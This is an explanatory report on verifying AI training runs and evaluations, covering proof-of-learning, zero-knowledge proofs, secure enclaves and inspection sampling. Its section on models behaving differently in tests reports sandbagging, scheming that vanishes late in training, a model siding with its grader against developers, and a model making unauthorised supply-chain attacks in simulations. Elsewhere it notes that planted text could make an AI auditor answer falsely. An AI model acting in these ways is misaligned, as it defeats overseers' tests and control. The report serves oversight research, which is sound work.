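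Fang and colleagues also asked whether anyone could prove such a method secure. They showed that, for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance, ε, that accepts that share. But nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the current weights, and there is no good mathematical model of that noise. The verifier will reject honest records if it sets ε too low and accept forged ones if it sets ε too high.

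A partial remedy is to scale the tolerance with the size of the step. With a fixed tolerance of 0.12, a declared step of 0.05 would match a repeated step of 0.05 in the opposite direction, because the two results are only 0.10 apart. If the steps may differ by at most half the length of the shorter one, the permitted difference falls to 0.025 and the directions can be no more than 30 degrees apart. This rules out the most obvious fakes, but it is not the best possible tolerance.

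Jia and colleagues conjectured that forging a proof by working backwards from the final weights to an acceptable starting point takes at least as much computing as training. Fang and colleagues also showed that this conjecture depends on the unsolved problem in learning theory of whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to find another training path that leads to them. Until somebody solves that problem, nobody can prove that proof-of-learning is secure or that it is insecure. They recommend relying more on cryptography, particularly on commitments to the training data.

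### A prover who knows the true run

An AI company hiding a forbidden run is in a stronger position than a thief with a stolen model, because it carried out the real run and has every record of it. It may also be willing to spend more. A thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training a model honestly, but Shavit points out that a company or state might pay twice the price of a forbidden run to keep it hidden.

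Shavit calls the resulting problem proof of training transcript. A solution consists of rules for how the prover must train and report, together with a test for the verifier to run. It has to meet three conditions:

- The test accepts a true transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁.
- The test takes no more than a computing time *J*.
- No method of forgery that takes less than a computing time *F* can produce a fake that the test accepts with a probability above 1 − δ₂.

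A fake is a transcript whose data or settings differ from those of the true one by more than an agreed amount. The verifier wants *J*, the cost of testing a transcript, to be small and *F*, the cost below which a fake will probably fail, to be enormous. For example, suppose one honest transcript in a thousand causes a false alarm (δ₁ = 0.001) and any fake that costs less than *F* fails at least 90% of the time (δ₂ = 0.9). If *J* were 1% of the cost of the original run and *F* were 100 times that cost, testing the transcript of a $100 million run would cost $1 million, while hiding the run would cost at least $10 billion.

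Shavit did not find a method that provably meets this definition and expects that finding one may take a long time, because proof-of-learning, an easier problem, has only unproven solutions. The 2023 paper instead suggests several ways to make forgery harder.

Shavit would require the prover to generate all starting weights by running a public program on a short random number called a seed. The verifier can run the same program and check that the weights match. This stops the prover from claiming that a suspicious set of weights is random and that no training has happened yet. It also stops the prover from reporting one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended, so that none exceeds the agreed limit. A 64-bit seed allows about 1.8 × 10^19 starting points, a tiny share of all possible weights, so a trained model will practically never be among them.

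This rule would prevent developers from starting from an existing model, which they often have good reason to do. The chain of records that Jia and colleagues proposed could cover such cases. The prover would link the new transcript to the old one, and the verifier would add up the computing recorded in both.

Another remedy is the advance commitment to data and settings described earlier. This is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts supply the data as training goes on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the developer instead commit in advance to how it will generate those attempts, including the tasks, the reward rules and the seeds for every random choice. Once the weights at a given moment are also fixed, these determine the attempts, so a verifier can regenerate any one of them to check it. The researchers would begin with tasks that a program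 can mark, such as mathematics problems or code with automatic tests. If another AI model awards the marks, that model needs a verified record too. They list the scheme, which depends on exact reproducibility, as an unsolved problem and do not claim to have built it.

Besides the secret tests, Shavit suggests that the verifier could ask follow-up questions, such as requesting several checkpoints between two saved ones, each with a lower error than the one before. An honest prover could recompute them on its own chips, while a forger might find that no valid answer exists.

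A snapshot from one chip contains only a shard of the model, so a forger might build a false model that matches the real one only in that shard. Shavit suspects that this is about as hard as any other forgery, because the invented parts would also need a believable training history and would have to pass the right signals to the genuine part at every step. Nobody has proved this informal argument.

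### Looking for traces of the training data

Repeating a segment takes so much compute that a verifier can do it for only a few. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment. They asked the narrower question of whether the prover trained the model on the data it declared.

Choi and colleagues' main test relies on a model performing unusually well on text it has just trained on. The verifier takes the model's average error on text that the prover kept out of training and subtracts its error on the passage in question. They found that this difference is largest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, and then fades. Suppose the average error on the unused text stays at 3.2. If the error on a passage is 3.2 at checkpoint 39, 2.9 at checkpoint 40 and 3.1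 at checkpoint 45, the difference rises from 0 to 0.3 and then falls to 0.1. This fits a declaration that the model trained on the passage between checkpoints 39 and 40. If the difference did not rise at checkpoint 40, the declaration would be doubtful.

The pattern appeared in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, and in the Pythia models, which researchers built to study training. It was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models. The pattern also appeared when the model went through the same data twice.

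The verifier can use this effect to estimate how much of the declared data the prover secretly left out. It measures how much each passage's score rose at the relevant checkpoint and finds the cutoff below which 10% of the unused passages fall. Genuine training passages rarely fall below this cutoff, but about 10% of any declared passages the prover skipped will. So if 3% of the declared passages fall below it, the prover can have skipped at most 0.03/0.10, or 30%, of them. If only 0.2% do, the maximum is 2%. A small sample of passages is enough for the estimate, though sampling error makes it less exact.

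The gradual fading also helps catch a prover who puts two unrelated checkpoints next to each other and claims that one led to the other. The second checkpoint lacks the weak traces of data from previous segments that a real one still shows.

Choi and colleagues also defend against attacks that use specially altered data. They require the prover to derive its seed from the whole dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one example therefore changes both, so a forger trying to invent examples that push the weights in a chosen direction cannot know what the weights will be when the model reaches those examples. Choi and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that finding a useful combination of examples and seed would take an impractical amount of computing.

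The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computing used for the original run, or about $1.3 million for a run that cost $100 million. According to the paper, they catch every previously published attack on proof-of-learning. The prover only has to fix the order of its data and the starting weights, and keep its seeds.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are not provably secure, and a new attack could defeat them. They also accept that a test that uses so little compute will almost certainly miss a change to just a few examples. The verifier can apply the test for memorised text only to text it has, so it cannot directly look for secret data that the prover added. Repeating a segment of the training would be more useful for finding such data, because the extra data would have made the weights differ from those the declared data produce.

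The method also assumes that the verifier can see the training data and weights and will keep them secret. A company might trust a domestic regulator to do this, but it would not trust a rival state.

### Checking answers to prompts

The verifier can check inference by running a recorded prompt through the declared model again. This is easier than repeating training in one respect, because the weights do not change and errors cannot build up in them. But a rounding difference can reverse the order of two candidate tokens with scores of 4.1372 and 4.1371. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, the repeated answer may then continue quite differently from the original, even though the prover did nothing wrong.

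The verifier can feed the recorded answer back into the model instead of letting it write a new one. At each position, the verifier checks whether the model would have chosen the recorded token, given the preceding text and the declared seed. If 995 of 1,000 tokens match and the other five were near-ties, the answer probably came from the declared model. If the model gives almost no chance to 200 of the tokens, the prover used another model or altered the answer.

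If the verifier accepts near-ties, the prover has room to hide data in its answers, a risk the 2026 network tap's designers warned about. Requiring exact reproduction would remove most of that room, but the verifier would need to know which requests the prover's chips processed together, because Cankaya notes that the size of the group affects the rounding. Companies that serve customers regroup requests constantly, so their records would have to include every grouping.

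Measurements by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give some reason to hope that exact reproduction would slow inference less than it slows training. Most of the extra time came from the part of training that works backwards through the model to adjust its weights, which inference does not need. However, they measured training with steady, planned batches of data, so their results are little guide to how much exact reproduction would slow a service where requests arrive at random.

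### Proofs in place of repetitions

All these checks need somebody other than the prover to handle secret data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because the prover would repeat the calculation itself and hand over only a short proof that it did so correctly.

To make such a proof, the prover's software translates the calculation into a huge number of small equations, called constraints, and shows that all of them hold. This takes a lot of computing. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one earlier system took about an hour to prove a single use of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. A faster one needed up to fifteen minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Training would take millions of passes through much larger models. Baker and colleagues estimate the overhead for training at roughly 500,000 times the original computing.

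Those systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. Their proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, like the arithmetic modulo 7 in the introduction but with a much larger number in place of 7. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which they round after each operation. The older systems first convert a model's numbers into whole numbers, so the results no longer match the chips' exactly. That may be acceptable when checking a single answer, but not when a verifier wants to know which operations the chips performed.

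The 2026 proposal keeps the chips' own number formats. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. For example, 6.5 is +1.625 × 2². Each part can be written as a whole number, and constraints can check that the chip multiplied, added and rounded the parts by the standard rules. Checking one multiplication and addition takes an estimated 90 constraints.

The prover also needs to commit to billions of numbers and later reveal only a few, so it uses a Merkle tree. It hashes each number, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that a number belongs to the tree, it supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 30 hashes for a billion numbers.

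The procedure has four stages:

1. **Commitment.** Before training, the prover publishes a hash that covers its dataset, its starting weights and a detailed description of the training procedure. The description itself stays secret.
2. **Initial proof.** The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The prover performs one complete training step on them and proves that it followed the description. This ties the description to a program that really runs.
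3. **Recording.** At every later step, the prover hashes six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model. A network tap separately hashes the traffic between servers, so the prover cannot simply invent a consistent set of results.
4. **Proofs of random steps.** After the auditor has signed the end of a stretch of the record, it reveals a seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps and which numbers the prover must prove. The prover loads the saved weights, repeats the calculation on its own chips and sends the proof.

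In the last stage, the prover should not learn the seed until training is over. Otherwise, it could correctly do the steps that the auditor will check and cheat in the rest.

The finished proof would be about 200 kilobytes, and an ordinary laptop could check it in milliseconds. Each step's proof could also include a running total of the FLOP used and show that it is below an agreed cap. Other versions could show that the training included no reinforcement learning, or that a public test flags less than a certain share of the data as dangerous.

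### What the proofs would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their estimates on a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, and a training budget of $100 million. Checking every multiplication in a single training step would take about 5.5 × 10^18 constraints. At the speed they assume, 1,024 chips would need about 170 years to do this. A well-known shortcut for checking large multiplications of this kind rejects correct results because of rounding.

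A training step consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The auditor checks most of the resulting tables, using 4,605 randomly chosen entries from each. If 1% of the entries in a table are wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is 0.99^4,605, or about 1 in 10^20. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 1%. If only one in 100,000 is wrong, the chance is more than 95%, so the sample will usually miss the problem.

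Sampling reduces the work for one step to 2.6 × 10^13 constraints, which 1,024 chips could prove in about seven hours for $14,000. (The paper gives the saving as 82,000-fold, but its own counts imply more than 200,000-fold.) Even this is too expensive to repeat throughout a run of 100,000 steps:

100,000 steps × $14,000 = $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget.

So the auditor would sample the steps as well. The paper's suggested mix costs $326,000, about 0.33% of the budget:

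| Type of check | Number | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation in a step | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 100 | $36,000 |
| A complete step | 10 | $140,000 |

Checking only a sample of the run saves work but can miss cheating. If the prover cheated in 100 of the 100,000 steps, ten random checks of complete steps would have only a 1% chance of including one of them. The 10,000 small checks would land on about ten of them, but each covers a single operation and would reveal nothing if the cheating happened elsewhere in the step. A prover that only wants to hide the size of its run is easier to catch. If it trained on twice as much data as it declared, half its steps would contain undeclared data, and seven random checks would have a 1 − (1/2)^7, or about 99%, chance of finding some.

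Making the run verifiable would cost the prover more during training than the proofs themselves. Reproducibility would add 1.6% to 8.2% to the cost of training and hashing an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%, or about $2 million to $10 million in total. That is near or above the 1% overhead that Shavit thought provers would readily accept, but below 20%. The prover must also store weights. One checkpoint takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes about 81 terabytes. To let the auditor choose from all 100,000 steps, the prover would have to store a thousand times as much or recreate the missing weights from occasional checkpoints, which also requires exact reproducibility.

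Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of reproducibility, though on a model with 7 billion weights, not 405 billion. The overhead of the proofs is an estimate, based on an expected 50 to 150 constraints per operation and a proving speed that may be optimistic.

No one has shown that the central part works, either. According to the paper, no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward stage of training for a complete language model in the chips' own number formats, even for a model with 1 million weights. Such a model would be about 400,000 times smaller than the one in the cost estimates. The paper describes this as the riskiest of thirteen unsolved problems and says that a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign. Another unsolved problem is how to match the traffic that the tap records with the intermediate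 results that the prover hashes, because the standard communication software does not arrange its data in a stable, documented way.

The proposal also leaves out much of how companies now train leading models, including reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe they can extend the design to cover these without starting again. They think a deployable prototype could be ready in about 36 months, or by mid-2029, if work on the unsolved problems goes well. So far they have a detailed plan and have measured one component of it, but they have not built a working system.

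### Training that appears in no record

A correct proof that one run took place, like any other record, does not rule out other runs. Shavit makes the same point about companies that voluntarily publish hashes of their transcripts.

The network tap in the 2026 proposal helps a little. Servers that train a model together exchange messages at every step, so the auditor can compare the number of exchanges with the number of declared steps. If the prover declared 100,000 steps and the tap recorded 130,000 rounds of messages, the prover would have to explain the other 30,000. But the tap records only traffic between the servers it monitors. A single server with eight H100s, running at full speed for a year, could do about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP without exchanging messages with any other server. That is most of the compute used to train GPT-3, though far below a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A data centre that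 the auditor doesn't know about would have no tap and could do much more.

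## Testing secret models and data without exposing them

To repeat a training step, or to test a model for dangerous skills, somebody has to load the prover's secrets into a computer. The prover fears that the verifier will steal its weights, code or customers' conversations. If the prover runs the test itself, the verifier fears that it could rig the test by loading a less capable model, altering the answers, or finding out the questions in advance and training the model on them.

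One side usually has to risk exposing its secrets. A company can read any questions that outside evaluators send to its public service, and evaluators can copy a model's weights if the company hands them over. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues say they know of no company that has given outsiders a leading model's weights so that the outsiders could keep their questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, because their results are hard to trust without it, whereas earlier position papers focused on the company's secrets.

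A trusted cluster, also called a secure evaluation environment, is a small, isolated set of computers meant to protect both sides. It takes in the secret evidence, runs a test and releases only the result.

### From a hash to a verdict

Suppose that a rule forbids companies to deploy any model that correctly answers more than 200 of 1,000 questions about making biological weapons. A test in a trusted cluster would have six steps:

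1. The prover gives the verifier hashes of its models, its data and the records of its chips' work.
2. The verifier picks a sample of these hashes, such as one version of a model.
3. The prover loads the plaintext, meaning the actual weights or data behind the chosen hashes, into the cluster.
4. The cluster hashes what it has received and compares the result with the hash from step 1.
5. The cluster runs the tests that both sides have agreed on.
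6. Only an agreed short answer leaves the cluster, such as "pass" or "fail".

The comparison in step 4 stops the prover from swapping in a safer model after the verifier has made its choice, but it does not show that customers use the hashed model. To check that, the verifier can pick some answers that a network tap recorded and have the cluster recompute them. If the weights that passed the test reproduce the recorded answers, the prover tested the model it deployed.

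In Cankaya's design, the cluster is inside the prover's data centre, so the secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form. If the cluster detects no violation, it releases only the hashes it checked. If it does detect one, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

The same approach works for training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how the non-profit used its PySyft software to examine an unpublished training dataset held by EleutherAI, an AI research group.

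### How much a short answer can reveal

A pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 answers carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, which is less than a page of text. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Copying it out through 10,000 answers a day would take more than four million years.

A few bits can still do harm if the verifier chooses its questions well. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so twenty answers can single out one item among about a million. Ten could reveal a training setting that the prover spent months finding. If the verifier had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights, 256 answers would reveal a typical 256-bit encryption key and give it the whole model. One answer is enough to reveal whether a certain journalist's conversations are in the prover's records.

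The parties therefore have to restrict the questions as well as the length of the answers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a procedure in which a researcher proposes questions and the model's owner must approve them before the researcher gets any answers. The parties can also combine results. Reporting how many of 10,000 tests a model passed takes 14 bits, and reporting only whether it passed enough of them takes one bit. But the verifier then learns less about what went wrong.

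Checking some rules requires judgement, for example about whether a conversation is part of a fraud. Cankaya cites a proposal called *Agentic Witnessing*, in which an AI auditor reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits each reply to two bits. The auditor can still be wrong, and the prover could plant text in the files that instructs it to answer "true".

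A rigged machine could also leak information through something other than the agreed answer. It could delay its reply briefly to signal a 1, or produce a deliberate error. Each error can reveal one bit, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many errors to tolerate before investigating.

These limits must be far stricter than those around the prover's main data centre, where a leak of a few hundred bits a second would be too slow to steal a model. In the cluster, the verifier may have programmed the machines that directly handle weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. However, the cluster might fit into three server racks, so the parties can guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

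### Confidential computing

The easiest way to build a trusted cluster today is to use the confidential computing features of commercial chips. These create an enclave, a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner cannot look into. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a new key, keeps that key on the chip, and destroys it when the enclave shuts down.

The chip also has to prove what software it is running. During manufacture, the chipmaker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When an enclave starts, the chip signs a hash of all the software in it. Each party checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches software it has inspected, and only then sends in its secrets. Anyone must be able to build exactly the same software from published code, because otherwise the parties couldn't tell from the hash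 what the software does.

As Trask and colleagues explain, these protections hold unless the computer's owner colludes with the chipmaker, or somebody extracts the chip's secrets.

In AI tests, the code is often secret too. A company may not want to show evaluators how it runs its model, and the evaluators may not want to show how they grade it. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. The enclave then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This protects the questions from theft, but the hidden code could still distort the test. For example, a company could hide a filter that makes the model refuse dangerous requests more often in the enclave than in public.

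### The UK pilot and its successor

In 2024, OpenMined tried out an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the trial used public material in place of real secrets. GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

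Each organisation first supplied a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents, so a researcher could write the test program without seeing the original. Both organisations reviewed and approved the program. Services run by Nvidia and Microsoft checked the enclave's signatures. The model and the data then went to the enclave over encrypted connections, the program ran, and the researcher received the result. The enclave then shut down and its contents disappeared.

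The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Writing and approving the program took the rest.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint test and complete it on commercial equipment. The pilot is weak evidence that an enclave would withstand a determined thief, because the participants were partners with nothing valuable at stake. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot missed the main goal, which was for two organisations to protect secrets they really had. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. A leading model also needs many chips, and the timing of messages between them could leak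 information.

Google DeepMind and several partners came closer in August 2026. They loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, into an enclave with a single H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from AILuminate, a collection of safety tests, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in Google DeepMind's account, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. According to MINT's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded the answers in its test and gave Google a confidential report,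 but nobody published a score.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their test. Google could not run the model with only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but a verifier that suspected Google of cheating would have had to rely on Google to rule it out.

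Both projects also needed the developer's consent. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, though comparable US organisations had access. TNW had not verified the report, and Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. Better protection for secrets removes one reason to refuse a test, but a developer may have others.

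### Attacks on enclaves

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker places a small, cheap device between a memory chip and its slot on the circuit board, and takes control of the core of the operating system. After three minutes, the enclave can no longer be trusted. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded that they do not design these products to withstand attackers with physical access.

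This exclusion is a serious problem for verification, because whoever houses the cluster has physical access to it. With that access, a prover could forge the enclave's signature and fake the test, and a verifier could read the weights. Guards would help against devices like this one, but some attacks need no physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists a 2026 software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the signing keys of some AMD server chips.

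Rival states would also have to trust the chipmaker. Cankaya doubts they would trust commercial suppliers to resist pressure from foreign governments or from the suppliers' own. Enclaves are therefore better suited to checks between a company and a domestic regulator, since neither expects the other to conspire with the chipmaker or break into the hardware.

### Computers that rivals could accept

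Two rivals could instead inspect the same machines together and guard them from then on. Baker and colleagues say that small clusters both sides can physically secure still need to be built, as do tamper-proof enclosures for servers.

Cankaya describes a precedent from arms control called CIVET, a system for examining nuclear warheads without revealing their design. It ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could fully inspect. The system analysed readings from a radiation detector and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed. A similar system, TRIS, used custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

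An AI cluster is much harder to inspect because it needs fast, complex chips, and guards cannot find a back door added at the factory. Inspectors could scan a chip's layout and compare it with the published design, but Baker and colleagues consider doing this reliably an unsolved problem. Cankaya would treat any chip a party did not make domestically as untrusted, even after inspection.

Cankaya proposes comparing the outputs of separately sourced machines, as with the network taps. At least three machines run the same computation, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Splitters send every input to all the machines, and the cluster releases an answer only if all their outputs match. Both sides then receive the same answer.

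If the prover's machine reports "pass" and the other two report "fail", nothing leaves the cluster, and the disagreement triggers an investigation. The prover would have to corrupt the other two machines in the same way to fake a pass. The verifier could smuggle out part of a model only by making all three machines give it as their answer. Either plan could succeed if the machines shared a flaw.

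The verifier sends its requests in through a one-way optical link. The link cannot carry data back because the receiving end has no laser and the sending end has no receiver. The answer comes out through the same kind of converter as the hashes from Cankaya's network taps.

Few parties can build a fast AI chip that they fully trust, so Cankaya divides the work between a simple computer that the party trusts and a fast chip that it does not. The simple computer sends the chip the inputs but not the result that the prover declared, so a corrupt chip cannot just copy that result. The chip does the calculation, and the simple computer compares the chip's result with the declared one. Because the simple computer needs only to manage data and compare results, it can be small enough to check thoroughly.

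Each party can block an answer by making its own machine disagree. A prover that expected to fail could do this every time and blame a fault. The agreement would have to treat repeated disagreements much like a refusal to be inspected, but Cankaya leaves open how to investigate them. The machines must also agree exactly despite their different hardware, so they have to reproduce how the prover's chips round numbers. Cankaya has demonstrated this in software for one model with 4 billion weights.

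Another open question is where to put the clusters. With one in every data centre, secrets would stay on site, but each cluster would be another place where they could leak. A few shared clusters would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its data to them. Similar ideas have worked on a small scale in the TrustGuard project, where researchers built a prototype of a simple device that rechecks a processor's work before letting any output through. Nobody has built or attacked the full evaluation environment that Cankaya proposes, so it is the least tested of the three approaches, though the most suitable for rival states.

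### Secret and open questions

Even in a perfectly secure cluster, the parties have to decide who may see the test questions. Keeping them secret prevents the prover from training its model to pass them. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that models score higher on tests that have leaked into their training data, and that the effect is larger in larger models. But if the questions are secret, the prover cannot check whether they are fair or whether some are designed to extract its trade secrets.

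If the questions are open, both sides can check them, but the prover can train for them.

As a compromise, the verifier can commit to a bank of 2,000 questions before the prover finishes its model. The prover then picks 500 at random to inspect, and the verifier uses only the other 1,500. If 20 of the 2,000 were improper, the prover would almost certainly find at least one of them. Questions also become less useful once the prover has seen them, so the verifier needs a steady supply of new ones. MLCommons, which runs AILuminate, keeps a reserve for this purpose.

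The verifier also has to count every attempt. According to MINT, Meta tested 27 private models on a public ranking site before it released Llama 4. Trask and colleagues, who do not name the company, note that it published only the best result. If a dangerous model had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and each attempt were independent, a prover with 27 attempts would have a 75% chance of passing at least once. Confidential testing makes repeated attempts easier to exploit because outsiders don't see the failures.

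### Models that behave differently in tests

A model may do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can train a model to do this, and a model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being evaluated. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) compares ten ways of detecting sandbagging. An enclave would record the low score and certify that nobody had altered it, but this would not show whether the model had sandbagged.

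One possible check is to compare the test results with records from the prover's chips. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in the test, but the recorded traffic shows that it often answered similar requests from customers, the test result is misleading. This check would not help with a model that nobody has used yet.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators should also examine versions of a model saved during training. MINT reports that Apollo expects some signs of scheming to appear partway through training and vanish before the final version. In one of Apollo's experiments, a late version of an OpenAI model sided with the program that graded it, against its developers' wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. A trusted cluster could test such versions without exposing them, provided the prover had committed to each one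 when saving it.

A capable model might attack the software that tests it. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Isolating the cluster limits the damage a model could do outside it, but doesn't prevent the model from interfering with the test. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop if a model changed the software testing it, because the hash would no longer match, but they have not tested this.

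The test also has to give the model the tools and time it would have in real use. A model that cannot write a working cyberattack in a single answer may manage it with a search engine, a computer to test code and several hours. If the cluster runs the model without tools on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, both sides can be sure of the score and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

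## How many chips and records to inspect

Each of these checks examines one chip, one answer or one stretch of training. A large prover has far more of these than anyone could examine, so the verifier has to pick a random sample. Cankaya expects that even a sparse sample would mean screening millions of workloads a day. The sample size needed depends mainly on how large a share of the prover's work the violation takes up.

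If a fraction q of the records is illicit, a record picked at random is innocent with probability 1 − q, and n random picks are all innocent with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of picking at least one illicit record is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 1% of the records are illicit and the verifier picks 300 at random, the chance of picking at least one illicit record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 picks work about as well on 30 million records as on 30,000. If a fraction q of the records is illicit, a 95% chance takes about 3/q picks and a 90% chance takes about 2.3/q.

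Sampling therefore works well against frequent violations and badly against rare ones. Suppose a company's models give 10 million answers a day and the verifier checks 3,000 of them at random. A fraud campaign that sends 10,000 messages a day makes up 0.1% of the answers, and the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If the campaign sends only 1,000 messages a day, the chance is 26% on the first day but reaches 95% after ten days, because the verifier draws a new sample each day and needs to find only one message. If a single answer contains an attack plan, the chance of checking that answer is 0.03%.

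The formula assumes that the prover committed to its records before it could know which would be picked, and that the test detects every illicit record in the sample. If the test detects only half of them, the effect is the same as halving q. In the first example, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%, and the verifier needs about 600 samples to restore it. More samples help only if the test's failures are independent of each other. If the prover has found a disguise that always defeats the test, taking more samples won't expose it.

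### Shavit's formula for chips

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine in person to find one that holds a snapshot from a forbidden training run. The worked example uses Chinchilla, the DeepMind language model named in the paper's title.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the training run to catch | 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP |
| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100) |
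| C | Number of chips the prover owns | 100,000 |
| T | Length of the run in days | 30 |
| Tm | Length of one monitoring period in days | 30 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Probability of detection that the verifier wants | 0.9 |
| s | Number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be found |

At full speed, the run needs H/(aT) chips, which is 222 in the example. These make up H/(aTC), or 0.22%, of the prover's stock. A chip from the run provides evidence only if it took a snapshot during the period. If snapshots occur at random, the chance that it took at least one is 1 − e^(−f·Tm), or 95% here. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 0.21% chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run. This is the value of q to use in the simple formula.

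The number of samples, n, is s × T/Tm, because a run that lasts several monitoring periods is exposed to several rounds of inspection. Requiring 1 − (1 − q)^n to be at least p, and solving for s, gives

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T.

The last line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has the inequality reversed. For Chinchilla, the number of chips to inspect, s, is about 1,090 every thirty days, or 13,300 a year, which is roughly one inspection a year for every eight chips.

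Shavit's results for other runs use the same settings:

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM, a Google model from 2022 | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
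| Projected model, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | Too large for this stock | 58 |

The number of inspections needed is proportional to the total number of chips and roughly inversely proportional to the size of the training run being sought. Finding a training run the size of GPT-3's takes hundreds of times more inspections than finding one of 10^26 FLOP.

### Runs just over the limit

If the agreed limit is H FLOP, the guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run does not show a violation, because the prover could have stopped training right afterwards. A run that stops just past the limit will almost certainly leave no snapshots from beyond it. A run that reaches 2H has spent H FLOP beyond the limit, and the formula applies to that second stretch.

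A verifier that wants to catch every run of size H or larger can put H/2 into the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. For a company with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the number rises from 6 chips every thirty days to 12. With an even smaller value, the verifier could catch a run before it finishes, if it inspects chips on a rolling basis.

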